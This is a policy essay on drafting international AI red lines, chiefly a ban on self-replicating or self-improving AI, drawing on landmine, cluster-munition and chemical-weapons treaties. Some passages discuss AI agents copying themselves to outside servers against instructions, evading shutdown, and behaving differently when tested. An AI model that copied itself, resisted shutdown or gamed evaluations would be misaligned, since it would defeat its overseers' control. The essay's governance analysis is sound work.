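In March 2024, Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and agreed on five red lines. According to their *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), AI systems must never be able to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance", including by building new systems of similar or greater ability. The other four red lines concern seeking power, helping to design weapons of mass destruction, carrying out cyberattacks, and deceiving designers or regulators about any of these dangers.

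The sentence on copying is well drafted. A system breaks it if it can either copy or improve itself, whatever its makers intended, and the only exception is when a person both approves and helps. The scientists were less strict elsewhere. An AI may not "unduly" increase its power or "substantially" help weapon designers, and a cyberattack has to cause "serious" losses. Some threshold is unavoidable, since even a search engine helps weapon designers a little, but a government could later argue over what each of these words means.

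On the second day the scientists presented their proposal to senior Chinese officials, who "expressed enthusiasm", according to FAR.AI's *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines*. Expressing enthusiasm at a meeting signals goodwill but doesn't commit anyone to the proposal.

A larger campaign followed in September 2025, when the Global Call for AI Red Lines urged governments to agree on limits by the end of 2026 (*Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement*, 2025). The campaign endorses no particular red line but offers examples, including a ban on developing and deploying AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization".

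The Global Call for AI Red Lines credits this example to senior Chinese and American scientists, but its wording is softer than the Beijing statement in two places. Improvement must now be "significant", and a person only has to authorize it, not help. The newer wording is better in one respect, because it names development and deployment as the prohibited acts. People who wanted a red line made these changes, probably for clarity, without any involvement from a reluctant government.

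The campaign also describes red lines as "the lowest common denominator on which states can agree". It means this as evidence that agreement is feasible, and it may be right. But in the CCW talks, the search for wording that every state could accept gave the most reluctant states their influence over the text.

In the six months after the launch, the organizers held six workshops in five countries, and the same six areas of risk came up each time. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026) lists seven areas, including loss of control and lethal autonomous weapons, and cautions that its specific red lines do not represent full consensus. Agreeing on an area is much easier than agreeing on a rule. Two governments can both call "loss of control" unacceptable while one means any system that ignores an instruction and the other means a machine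 that has taken over the world. At the start of December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement the campaign asked for.

### One red line with five qualifiers

A worked example shows how a government could narrow such a rule. The starting point is a simple version of the Beijing text: no AI system may be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval. Four cases help to test it:

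- an open-weight agent, built on a model that anyone can download, that can copy its own files and start the copy
- a laboratory's research agents, which write training code and run experiments for the next model under a general go-ahead from staff
- a company's agent that copies itself to outside servers against its instructions
- malware that somebody has built around a self-copying model

Only the last two are hypothetical. In December 2024, Pan and colleagues at Fudan University reported that two open-weight models, given suitable software tools and told to replicate, produced a working copy of themselves in 50 and 90 percent of trials. Both models are now old. As for improvement, Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent built on its Gemini models, had found a way to shorten Gemini's training by 1 percent. Laboratories now routinely use models to write training code,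 generate training data and grade other models' answers.

The unqualified rule covers the open-weight agent, the runaway agent and the malware. The laboratory is a harder case, because its managers could call their general go-ahead "explicit human approval". If one signature can authorize a year of automated research, the laboratory can easily escape the rule even before any government adds qualifications. The Beijing text requires human assistance, so somebody would at least have to take part.

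The rule may also cover too much. Coding agents often divide up a job by starting more instances of the same model, which is a kind of copying that no treaty needs to prohibit. So there are legitimate reasons to narrow the rule, and each of the following requests would sound reasonable in a negotiation.

Suppose a delegate first asks that the ban apply only to systems that copy or improve themselves "fully autonomously", so that it doesn't outlaw a programmer who uses AI to tidy up AI code. The ban would then no longer cover the laboratory, where a person chose the goal and reads the results, or coding agents that start helpers, since a user gave them the task. Whether it covers the open-weight agent would be arguable, because the Fudan researchers told their models to replicate but the models worked out the steps by themselves.

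Another delegate adds "and impossible to shut down", arguing that an off switch makes a system manageable. This exempts every system that runs only in a company's own data centre. It also exempts the open-weight agent, because whoever runs it can turn off the computer, even though nobody could turn off every downloaded copy. The ban now covers only systems that have spread to machines their owners can't reach.

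The next request is that the system be "designed for the purpose". This protects companies from liability for accidents, but it also exempts the runaway agent, which its makers designed to write software or answer customers, and leaves only the malware covered. The earlier qualifiers have already exempted some laboratory work that a purpose test alone might have covered, because people supervise that work and can stop it. OpenAI, for example, announced in October 2025 that it aimed to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

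A state could also limit the ban to systems that improve or spread "beyond human expectations", a phrase from China's 2022 paper. The ban would then exclude malware built to spread, because its author expects it to. It would also cover less as experts got better at foreseeing dangers. The Global Call cites a forecast, from a 2024 Google DeepMind safety evaluation, that AIs could become able to replicate across the internet as early as late 2025, with a median date of 2027. An AI that did so in 2027 would be within expectations, so the ban would not cover it.

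Finally, the ban would apply only to systems "causing catastrophic harm". This is much worse than "capable of causing", because nobody can prove a breach until the catastrophe has begun, and the ban covers only systems that nobody can then stop.

| Wording, each row adding to the one above | Open-weight agent | Laboratory's research agents | Runaway company agent | Self-copying malware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
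| Able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval | Yes | Yes? | Yes | Yes |
| Fully autonomous | ? | No | Yes | Yes? |
| Impossible to shut down | No | No | Yes, once it has spread | Yes, once it has spread |
| Designed for the purpose | No | No | No | Yes |
| Beyond human expectations | No | No | No | No? |
| Causing catastrophic harm | No | No | No | No, until the harm occurs |

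The final version restricts no current system or laboratory practice. It also adds little to existing law, since many countries already punish people who release destructive malware. A government could vote for it in good faith without changing anything its laboratories do.

Some qualifiers weaken the red line more than others. "Fully autonomous" alone exempts supervised AI research, which is the closest thing to self-improvement that laboratories now do, and "impossible to shut down" exempts nearly everything else that a company runs for itself. A government that wanted to protect its AI industry could keep only those two and concede the others.

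### Similar wording in European texts

The European Union's AI Act already contains prohibitions with cumulative conditions. Article 5, which has applied since February 2025, bans certain uses of manipulative AI, but only if all of these are true:

- the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques
- their objective or effect is to distort people's behaviour materially, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision
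- people therefore take a decision that they would not otherwise have taken
- the decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to

A shopping assistant that bullies customers into buying an overpriced kettle probably doesn't cross the red line, because the harm is small, but one that talks a pensioner out of their savings probably does. A system that costs ten million people a few euros each is harder to classify, because a company could argue that nobody suffered significant harm.

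Still, Article 5 isn't empty. Its conditions tend to occur together, because manipulation that works usually impairs a decision and changes it. The law also uses "or" in key conditions, so a distorting effect is enough without an objective, and harm need only be likely. The legislators widened the ban from the European Commission's first draft in 2021, which covered only subliminal techniques used in order to distort behaviour. Companies that break it risk fines of up to 7 percent of their worldwide turnover.

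European governments protected themselves elsewhere in the Act by exempting systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence service could therefore run a manipulative system that a company may not sell. Article 5 also doesn't ban AI systems that copy or improve themselves.

The Paris Call of November 2026 is weaker, though it is a different sort of text, a voluntary declaration that sets no limit on what a model may do. In the version in the Dutch Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), developers promise to support independent evaluation of their models "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk". The same sentence adds "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that has never let outsiders test its models could argue that refusing is consistent with its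 existing practices.

Developers also promise mechanisms to "shut down model operations within their control", including during training and internal use. Covering internal use is valuable because a company's most advanced models may never reach the public. The limit to operations "within their control" is reasonable, since no company can promise to turn off a computer it doesn't own. But it leaves out models that have copied themselves elsewhere and models whose weights are already public, which would be the hardest to stop.

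Each country can also decide how demanding its commitment is, because the signatories commit to strict compliance with safety standards that "competent national authorities" have established or recognized. China's 2022 paper on weapons similarly left the regulation of weapons in its acceptable category to national measures.

The Dutch list has nine governments and nine companies. A day after the meeting, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) listed six countries and ten companies. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Stanciuc also reports that CeSIA, the French safety group that manages the Global Call, thought the declaration lacked enforcement power.

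### What Washington and Beijing have said about human control

On 16 November 2024 in Lima, President Biden and President Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". The statement lists no conditions that a weapon must meet, so it covers every nuclear weapon in both arsenals. It would be a good red line if it were binding, but the two governments published it in their accounts of a meeting, with no treaty and no way to verify compliance.

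The statement also covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. An AI system that reports an incoming missile, or ranks the possible responses, could leave a president with ten minutes to decide and only one recommended option, and a human would still have made the decision. American policy had gone further in 2022, when the Pentagon's nuclear review promised a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to informing and carrying out the president's decision. The statement therefore added nothing to what the United States had already promised, but it was China's first public commitment of this kind.

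The Global Call says the principle the two countries agreed on also covers "critical command-and-control decisions", which is broader than what the presidents affirmed. Campaigners have an understandable reason to read a precedent generously, but widening a government's promise gives it credit for a commitment it hasn't made.

Xi and President Trump discussed AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, and the main account of a military pledge comes from the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, who described it to CNBC the next day. Reuters (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, quotes three versions from that interview. ("SI", for super intelligence, is the Trump administration's name for AI.)

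1. Humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that SI makes.
2. SI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".
3. "No major military operation should be launched without a human being involved."

The differences are large for a drone that circles over a valley and attacks any tank it finds. Under Bessent's broadest version, a human would have to be involved when the drone picks a tank. Under the version about major actions, the drone could attack on its own, because attacking one tank is hardly a major military action. The version about launching an operation would allow a fleet of such drones if a general had ordered the offensive. Even the broadest version requires only that a human be "involved", and nobody has specified how. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained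 how the pledge would work.

Bessent was speaking off the cuff in a television interview, and it would be unfair to read his remarks like a treaty, but no joint text has been published.

The Chinese account has no military pledge. According to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi said that the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". Xinhua's longer report in Chinese has the same sentence and adds that Trump wanted more cooperation on superintelligence, farm products and energy. Official accounts of such meetings are selective, so the omission doesn't prove that Bessent was wrong, but it does mean that China could later deny having promised anything specific.

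Trump, Xi and Vladimir Putin also issued a joint declaration on peace that day. According to Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, they agreed on UN reform, refined fuel, keeping international courts out of their affairs, and the old vow against nuclear war. They could have used the declaration to put a line on military AI in writing, if all three had wanted one. In Geneva that same week, American and Russian diplomats were weakening the mandate for talks on autonomous weapons.

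The two countries have made somewhat more progress on procedure. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that they agreed in September to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, though it was unclear which incidents would count. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent hoped to exchange ways of "keeping human judgment firmly in command" of AI. ChinaTechNews.com noted in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) that Trump said in September he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead.

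### Chinese texts on loss of control

China defined unacceptable autonomous weapons narrowly, but so far it hasn't done the same for loss of control over AI. Xi's call in Shenzhen for AI to remain under human control at all times repeated one in China's Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023. Read literally, this standard is very demanding, and it doesn't exempt systems that lack some further feature.

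The AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0, which a Chinese standards committee published in September 2025, is more detailed. One of its principles is preventing loss of control, and one of the future risks it describes is an AI that makes a sudden, unexpected leap in intelligence, acquires resources, copies itself and competes with humans for control. This is fairly close to the Beijing scientists' concerns, and the "unexpected" part is similar to the "evolution" feature in China's weapons paper.

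But the framework describes a risk, and developers don't have to find every element of the description in one system before taking precautions. Its weakness is that it is guidance, so a Chinese laboratory would not break the law by ignoring it, although other Chinese rules on AI do bind companies.

Nobody knows which approach China would take if it had to turn "always under human control" into a prohibition. Its diplomats could propose to ban any AI system that people can't reliably stop, or only systems that no human controls at any point, that nobody can stop by any means and that evolve beyond expectations. Both proposals would fit Xi's sentence. The same uncertainty applies to the United States, where "involved" and "major" are at least as open to interpretation, and to the European governments that signed the Paris Call.

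No state has yet clearly endorsed an AI red line and then emptied it by adding conditions that must all be met. States have had little to empty, because they have not begun to negotiate a binding red line on self-replication or loss of control. The closest examples are promises with no legal force, so states did not need a narrow definition to avoid being bound. The forecast that states will empty a red line this way rests mostly on the weapons talks, and therefore depends on how far AI resembles weapons.

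### Where the comparison with weapons fails

The weapon China defines as unacceptable is one an army would be unlikely to want, but it is close to the system that many AI safety researchers fear most. Apart from the explosive charge and the indiscriminate killing, the definition describes a machine that acts without human control, that nobody can stop, and that learns in ways its makers did not expect. The rest of the wording might therefore apply to a real AI system, even though the full definition covers no real weapon.

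One reason is that the features may occur together more often in AI than in weapons. In weapons, learning and indiscriminate killing work against each other. In advanced AI, a system capable enough to surprise its makers may also be better at avoiding shutdown, and a system that avoids shutdown is by definition escaping human control. In the earlier example, where each of five features was present in half of all systems, the cumulative test caught about 3 percent of systems. It would catch half if the features always occurred together.

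Developers also want some of these features. Companies compete to build AI that works for days without supervision and does things nobody taught it. They don't want a system they can't stop, but they might build one by accident while pursuing the features they do want.

Even so, the wording would apply too late, just as it would for a drone that starts attacking buses after its radio link fails, and by then an advanced AI could have done far more damage than the drone. The Global Call's "termination principle" is better because a regulator could check compliance while people still have control. It would prohibit developing AI systems that "cannot be immediately terminated if meaningful human control over them is lost".

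Private companies build most advanced AI, so a state that accepts an AI red line mainly restricts firms, whereas one that bans a weapon restricts its own army. The state already inspects and fines firms for other reasons, so it may find a real limit on AI easier to accept. But it may also regard those firms as national assets and protect them as it would an army. Companies can also hold a red line without their government. According to the Global Call, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to drop limits on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. Over a thousand employees of Google and OpenAI urged their own companies to keep the same limits. "Fully autonomous" is a narrow term in a company's contract as well, so what the limit covered would depend heavily on how the contract defined it.

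Outsiders can also measure some AI capabilities before anyone uses the system. A tester can give a model a computer and see whether it copies itself, whereas whether a weapon is indiscriminate depends partly on where an army fires it. IDAIS's later *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* calls for developers to demonstrate to their national authorities that a system will not cross the red lines. Some companies already use thresholds of this kind. OpenAI's framework, as the Global Call quotes it, would "halt further development" at a critical level of cyberattack capability until adequate safeguards exist, though OpenAI set that threshold itself and can change it.

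Testing has limits. A model may fail with one set of tools and succeed with better ones a month later, and a capable model might behave differently if it recognizes a test. The Beijing scientists anticipated the second problem with their red line on deception. Measurement makes it harder for a state to exploit a vague capability criterion, but it does little about the wording "designed for the purpose", because no test of a model reveals what its makers intended.

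The best argument for accepting a narrow AI ban is probably that AI changes quickly. A landmine doesn't change, so a definition that excludes it now will always exclude it. But AI systems gain abilities within months, so a category that is empty when diplomats sign a treaty could include real systems before the treaty enters into force. However, companies could change their designs just as quickly to avoid the ban, and if it covered only what exceeds human expectations, those expectations would rise with every new model.

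## How to draft a prohibition that covers real systems

Drafters of an AI red line can learn from three treaties that ban weapons armies owned in large numbers: the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1992, the landmine convention of 1997 and the cluster munitions convention of 2008. Their negotiators also faced requests for narrower wording, and in the landmine talks they refused most of these requests. The eight steps below follow roughly the order in which drafters have to make their choices, each of which has drawbacks.

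### Step 1: list the systems

Before proposing a definition, drafters should list the systems the ban must cover and those it must leave alone. They can then test each proposed wording against both lists. China's five features would have failed this check because they cover no system that could have been on the first list.

The check also applies to exemptions. At the Oslo conference that completed the landmine treaty in September 1997, Australia asked for an exemption for mines whose effects could be limited to combatants, and the other delegations refused. One reason, according to Maslen and Herby (1998) in *An international ban on anti-personnel mines*, was that nobody believed such mines existed or were under development.

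Listing specific systems has drawbacks because governments and companies keep their most advanced systems secret, and the owner of a listed system will lobby to have it removed. Lists also go out of date, so drafters should use them to test a definition, not to replace it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's lists of chemicals only determine what inspectors check. In the text published by the OPCW, which oversees the treaty, a chemical can count as toxic without being on any list.

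### Step 2: choose capability or purpose

In 1996 the CCW's parties defined an anti-personnel mine as one "primarily designed" to explode when a person touches it or comes near. The Red Cross feared that a state could claim an obvious anti-personnel mine had some other primary purpose. Austria kept the phrase in its first draft of the landmine convention, and governments meeting in Vienna in February 1997 were about evenly divided over it. Austria removed "primarily" the next month, and the final convention omits it.

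The final text, as published by UNMAS, the UN's mine action service, still has the word "designed", but the definition depends only on how the mine goes off, not on its owner's plans. An engineer can check this by examining the fuse. The Oslo negotiators also accepted that devices improvised or adapted to work as anti-personnel mines count as such mines. Canada's *Anti-Personnel Mines Convention Implementation Act* (1997) put this into national law by covering mines "altered" to work that way as well as those designed to.

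Removing "primarily" from the definition meant accepting an exception. Many anti-vehicle mines have anti-handling devices, which set off the mine if somebody tampers with it. The owners of these mines wanted to keep them, so the convention doesn't cover them. But some devices are so sensitive that a passer-by could set them off with an innocent touch, and several governments argued in Oslo that a mine with such a device should still count as anti-personnel. The definition quoted in Landmine Monitor's *Antivehicle Mines with Antihandling Devices* refers to attempts to "intentionally disturb" the mine, so the exception brought a question about intention back into the treaty.

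For AI, a capability test would measure what a competent tester can get a system to do. The GGE chose the same approach for autonomous weapons in paragraph 25 of its 2026 report. A capability test covers more systems with legitimate purposes than a purpose test does, so its exemptions need more careful drafting.

### Step 3: use "or" for the ban and "and" for exemptions

The Chemical Weapons Convention defines chemical weapons as toxic chemicals, the munitions designed to release them, and the equipment designed for use with those munitions, "together or separately". An empty gas shell is therefore a chemical weapon, and a state can't escape the ban by storing the shells in one place and the gas in another.

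The cluster munitions convention has a strict cumulative test, but uses it for an exemption. The treaty text in the ICRC's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each. A munition built to avoid the usual dangers is exempt only if it meets all five of these conditions:

- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than four kilograms
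- each is designed to detect and engage a single target
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic self-deactivating feature

Like China's ban, the exemption is narrow because all of its conditions must be met, but here that requirement makes it harder for the manufacturer to escape the prohibition.

This approach also has drawbacks. A company can use the five conditions as a guide to building a product it can advertise as lawful, even if the electronics fail in combat. If any one trigger is enough to ban a system, a trigger that is too broad makes the whole ban too broad, so each one should describe something dangerous enough to prohibit by itself.

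### Step 4: add a catch-all

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical is any chemical that can kill people or animals, temporarily incapacitate them or permanently harm them through its action on life processes. All such chemicals count as weapons unless the holder intends them for a permitted purpose. The permitted purposes are:

- peaceful work such as industry, farming and medicine
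- protection against chemical weapons
- military uses that don't depend on the chemical being toxic
- law enforcement, including riot control

If a chemist invents a new nerve agent tomorrow, the ban already covers it.

The exception depends on intention, which is normally a weakness, but it applies only "as long as the types and quantities are consistent with such purposes". A laboratory could plausibly claim to need a gram of nerve agent for research, but not a tonne. An AI rule could likewise allow security research on self-copying software, provided the computing power is proportionate to that purpose.

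A catch-all prohibition puts the burden of justification on people with a good reason to hold a covered item, and disputes shift to the list of permitted purposes, as happened with tear gas. Chayes, Meselson and Smith argued in *Proposed Guidelines on the Status of Riot Control Agents* that every riot control agent is also a toxic chemical, so the general rule applies to it and it is allowed only for the listed purposes.

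### Step 5: regulate whatever the ban leaves out

The landmine convention doesn't cover anti-vehicle mines, but the CCW's 1996 mine protocol still regulates them for states that have accepted it. Maslen and Herby point out that the protocol restricts the use and transfer of these mines, and makes whoever lays a mine of any kind responsible for removing it after the fighting. A weaker treaty can therefore be useful for regulating weapons that a stronger one leaves out.

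Drafters can do this more simply in one text by defining a wide class of systems, banning some of them, and regulating "all other" systems in the class. Stop Killer Robots' *Box I* (2025), a statement to the GGE, recommended keeping a broad characterization for this reason and placing both the bans and the duties inside it. This approach would at least have regulated the tank-hunting drone with no radio link.

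The leftover class will contain many harmless systems, so drafters will meet justified resistance unless the duties attached to it are light. They should also avoid calling the class "acceptable", since it may include systems that nobody has examined yet.

### Step 6: name the tester and the test

The Chemical Weapons Convention exempts some factories that can make less than a tonne a year of the most tightly controlled chemicals. The treaty measures capacity as output under conditions "optimized for maximum quantity", so an owner cannot qualify by running the factory slowly. This output is measured in one or more test runs, or calculated if there is no test figure.

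An AI test should work the same way. The testers would give the model the best tools available, train it further for the task, and see how much of the task it can do. The drafters would also have to specify who the testers are. A company knows its own model best but wants it to pass, while a regulator may lack the staff or the computers. An outside laboratory chosen by the regulator and paid by the company is probably the best compromise, though it would need access to the company's unreleased models.

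A test can miss a dangerous ability by chance, even with good tools and a model that performs at its full ability. If a model can copy itself to another computer in 5 percent of attempts, it has about a 60 percent chance of failing every time in ten trials and seeming safe. Testers would need to see 59 failures in a row to be 95 percent confident that the true rate is below 5 percent, and even that rate is high for a system that will make thousands of attempts.

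Tests can also overstate what a model can or will do. If someone leaves a password in an open file, a model that gets in with it has shown only that it can find and use a password. A model that copies itself when told to, as those in the Fudan experiments did, has the ability but may never do so unprompted. A capability rule should still count the ability, but the developer should be able to challenge the result and have another laboratory repeat the test.

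Negotiators of the landmine treaty disagreed about inspection. Norway, Sweden and Switzerland thought that a humanitarian treaty didn't need detailed verification and that requiring it might discourage states from joining. Uruguay wanted effective checks so that the treaty would be more than a statement of good intentions. They settled on regular reports and fact-finding missions. That may be enough for mines, because they injure people and stay in the ground where others can find them. A laboratory that lets a model train its successor leaves no such evidence outside the building, so an AI treaty needs stronger checks.

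### Step 7: plan for changes, reservations and declarations

Parties to the cluster munitions convention hold a review conference five years after it enters into force, and can adopt amendments by a two-thirds vote. An amendment binds only the states that accept it. Five years is too long for AI, where a test can be out of date within months. An AI treaty could keep the basic ban fixed and let the parties update the tests and thresholds every year. Some parliaments will dislike this, because their states would be agreeing to limits they haven't seen.

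The landmine and cluster munitions conventions both prohibit reservations, which are statements that exempt a state from part of a treaty. When the landmine convention was negotiated in Oslo, several governments tried to allow reservations during armed conflict, or to remove the prohibition on reservations altogether. One proposed letting a state use mines "under exceptional circumstances for its national security". The others rejected this because it would have undermined the whole treaty.

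States can still declare how they understand a text. When Canada ratified the landmine convention, it declared that its soldiers could take part in UN operations alongside a state that used mines. The cluster munitions convention deals with the same problem in Article 21, which allows joint operations with non-members but still bars members from, among other things, using cluster munitions themselves. This is better because every party has the same exception and can see its limits.

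Besides giving its reading of the word "must", Türkiye put on record in September 2026 that nothing in the GGE's report should affect legitimate research, development and industry, or require anyone to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. A state could make a similar declaration about an AI treaty to keep outside testers away from its laboratories. Drafters can't prevent every such statement, but they can require states to make them before joining, publish them, and give the other parties a fixed time to object. If no one objects, governments may later treat that state's reading as the agreed one.

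### Step 8: choose the forum

Norway's rules for the Oslo conference allowed a two-thirds vote whenever consensus failed. Only states that had already endorsed the aim of a full ban could vote, and the rest could attend as observers. The United States sought exceptions for Korea, for anti-personnel mines packaged with other weapons, and for mines that one state keeps on another's territory. It got none of them and didn't join the treaty.

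Majority rule protects the wording, because no single state can insist on another qualifier. Its cost is that outvoted states can stay away.

The CCW may have a way around its veto. According to Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), any party can propose a new protocol under Article 8 of the convention, and the UN Secretary-General convenes a conference to negotiate it if a majority of the parties (at least 65) agree. By September 2026, 70 parties favoured negotiations, which seems to be enough. The conference would still have to choose its own voting rules, and neither Russia nor the United States would have to accept the result.

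### Repairing the self-replication red line

Removing the five qualifiers from the ban on AI systems that copy or improve themselves would not be enough, because the simple version accepted blanket approvals and also covered harmless coding agents. A version that follows the steps above might look like this:

1. **Ban.** Nobody may develop, keep, use, publish or transfer an AI system that can do any one of the following: copy itself onto a computer without the owner's permission and run there; plan and run training that makes a general-purpose model more capable; or keep running after its operator has ordered it to stop.
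2. **Exemption.** A system is exempt only if all of these are true: it runs only on registered computers that its developer controls; an outside tester has confirmed in the past six months that the developer can stop every copy; a named person approves each training run in advance, with a limit on time and computing power; and the regulator can read a log of all copies and training runs.
3. **Other systems.** Whoever runs any other AI system that can start copies of itself or change its own model must be able to stop it, and must report copies that nobody authorized.
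4. **Catch-all.** "System" means a model together with its tools and any other models it works with, however the developer divides them.
5. **Test.** A laboratory chosen by the regulator tests a system before its developer releases it or uses it widely inside the company. One confirmed success in the agreed number of trials is enough.
6. **Changes.** The parties update the tests every year by a two-thirds vote, and no state may make reservations.

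The three-question test gives roughly these results:

| Question | Red line with five qualifiers | Repaired red line |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | No current system | Research agents that run training, and any agent that can break into other computers |
| Addition to existing law | Almost nothing | Approval for each training run, outside tests before internal use, and no publication of models that can spread by themselves |
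| Escape cost | Very low, since an off switch is enough and leaves the system as dangerous as before | High, since the developer must remove three abilities or meet four conditions, and the system is then much less dangerous if the approvals are real |

Of the four cases used to test the earlier versions, the repaired ban covers self-copying malware and a company's runaway agent. It also covers the agent before it escapes, because the ability to spread is enough to trigger the ban. A laboratory's research agents can continue only under the four conditions, so most laboratories would have to replace a general go-ahead with separate approvals. The open-weight agent that copies itself only on its user's computer is regulated but not banned. If it could also break into other computers, nobody could legally publish it, because its developer would have no way to stop every copy.

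This version still has large gaps. The easiest way around it is probably to have one manager approve two hundred training runs in a single morning. A limit on how many runs one person may approve would help a little. A company could also move to a country outside the treaty, and no rule can recall a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. "More capable" also needs an agreed measure, and developers would certainly argue about it.

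### When a ban covers ordinary systems

A drafter trying to avoid an empty ban may write one that is too broad. Armies used chlorine as a poison gas in 1915, but it also disinfects drinking water. A ban on toxic chemicals without a list of permitted purposes would have stopped waterworks from using it. Similarly, a ban on any AI that "improves itself" could cover a spam filter that retrains every night on new messages, which is why the repaired version refers to general-purpose models.

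Test errors also matter more when a prohibition is broad. Suppose regulators test 10,000 systems, of which 20 are dangerous. If the test finds 18 of those and wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest, it flags about 218 systems, and only 8 percent of them are dangerous. Regulators would spend most of their time on harmless products and might start granting waivers in bulk. Those waivers could weaken the ban as much as a bad definition would, while attracting less public attention.

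A list of exempt systems is the best protection against an overly narrow definition. If a delegate wants narrower wording, the chair can ask which system the present wording would wrongly ban, and then exempt that system without changing the definition. The GGE could have answered China's worry about battlefield flares this way. The cluster munitions convention addresses a very similar worry in half a sentence, by excluding munitions designed to release flares or smoke.

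Too many such exceptions would make a treaty unreadable. But an exception for flares affects only flares, unlike a new condition in the main definition, which would apply to every system.

### Whether broad bans lose the powerful states

The United States, China and Russia have joined neither the landmine convention nor the cluster munitions convention. A government that prefers narrow bans can reasonably ask how much a well-drafted treaty can achieve without those three countries.

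In *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) measured a treaty's depth by how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. Because states generally comply with their treaties, other scholars had concluded that enforcement matters little and that most breaches are management problems, such as unclear rules. Downs and colleagues replied that compliance is often high because states write treaties that require little of them. The ban on plastic fragments has an excellent compliance record for this reason. A ban that requires no change in behavior has no effect, even if it covers 128 states.

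Shallow treaties can become deeper, but deepening them can bring back the same trade-off between depth and participation. The 1992 climate convention only encouraged states to stabilize their emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set numerical limits for developed countries, but the United States never ratified it. Enforcement also seems to matter more as treaties demand more. One comparison of environmental agreements found a correlation of 0.74 between their depth and the extent of their enforcement.

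A treaty can also start with strict terms and gain members over time. The landmine convention had just over 120 signatories in 1997 and 166 parties by December 2025. None of the major holdouts joined, though, so it matters more whether the convention influenced states that stayed outside.

The Mine Ban Treaty probably influenced the United States for a long time. Abramson (2026) notes in *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* that the United States made no new anti-personnel mines, used them only in one incident in Afghanistan in 2002, and transferred none that the treaty bans until it sent some to Ukraine in 2024. It was also the largest funder of mine clearance. This is close to how a member would behave, although the United States also had little need for minefields in the wars it was fighting. On 2 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered a new policy that lets American commanders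 decide where to use self-deactivating mines, with no geographical limits.

Russia and Myanmar, which are also outside the treaty, have used mines extensively, according to Landmine Monitor's *Major Findings* (2025).

The evidence for the cluster munitions convention is weaker. Human Rights Watch (2025) counted at least seven American transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Humanity & Inclusion's *2026 Monitor Warns of Growing Threats to Cluster Munition Ban* (2026) lists Iran, Myanmar, Russia, Thailand and Ukraine as recent users, all of them outside the convention. It also lists China among the countries with recent evidence of production. The convention's members appear to have complied, but the stigma did little to restrain non-members once they were at war.

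The objection is stronger for AI than for mines. Dozens of countries could make a landmine, while American and Chinese companies build nearly all of the most capable AI models. A broad red line that neither country accepted would not cover most of the dangerous work. Other governments could still bind foreign companies that sell in their markets, as the EU does, but their rules wouldn't cover a model that a company uses only internally.

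Drafters who need to make concessions can offer more time instead of a narrower definition. The first Austrian draft of the landmine convention gave states one year to destroy their stockpiles and five to clear their minefields. The final text extended these deadlines to four and ten years, and allowed further extensions for clearance. These changes made the convention easier to join without narrowing the ban, though they weren't enough for the United States. Drafters can also reduce the number of red lines. A strict agreement between the United States and China on one AI ability, such as spreading to other people's computers, would probably achieve more than a global agreement on five abilities with qualifiers on each.

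### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Some states have also left the broad treaties. Lithuania's parliament voted 103 to 1 to quit the cluster munitions convention, according to Defence Blog's *Lithuania exits cluster munitions convention amid geopolitical tensions*. The defence minister, Laurynas Kasčiūnas, argued that such conventions matter when all countries adhere to them, and Russia did not. Lithuania became the first state to leave a humanitarian disarmament convention when its withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, as Cluster Munition Monitor (2025) noted. At least 47 countries condemned the withdrawal.

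Five countries then left the landmine convention. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania submitted their withdrawals on 27 June 2025, Finland on 10 July and Poland on 20 August (Human Rights Watch, 2025). Each withdrawal took effect six months later. Finland, Lithuania and Poland plan to produce mines again. With Lebanon's recent accession, the convention has 162 parties, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026).

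These exits support the objection. The countries that left all fear Russia, which never joined the treaty, and they came to see their own membership as a handicap. Governments could see an AI red line the same way if a rival foreign lab seemed to be ignoring it.

The withdrawals are also evidence that the bans had real content. A state leaves a treaty only when the treaty forbids something it wants to do, and no state has needed to leave the protocol on plastic fragments. A narrower landmine convention might have kept all five countries as members while letting them lay mines. They at least left on a set date, after a parliamentary debate and six months' notice, so their neighbours knew what had changed. Neighbours get no such notice when a state stays in a treaty and relies on a definition too narrow to cover real systems.

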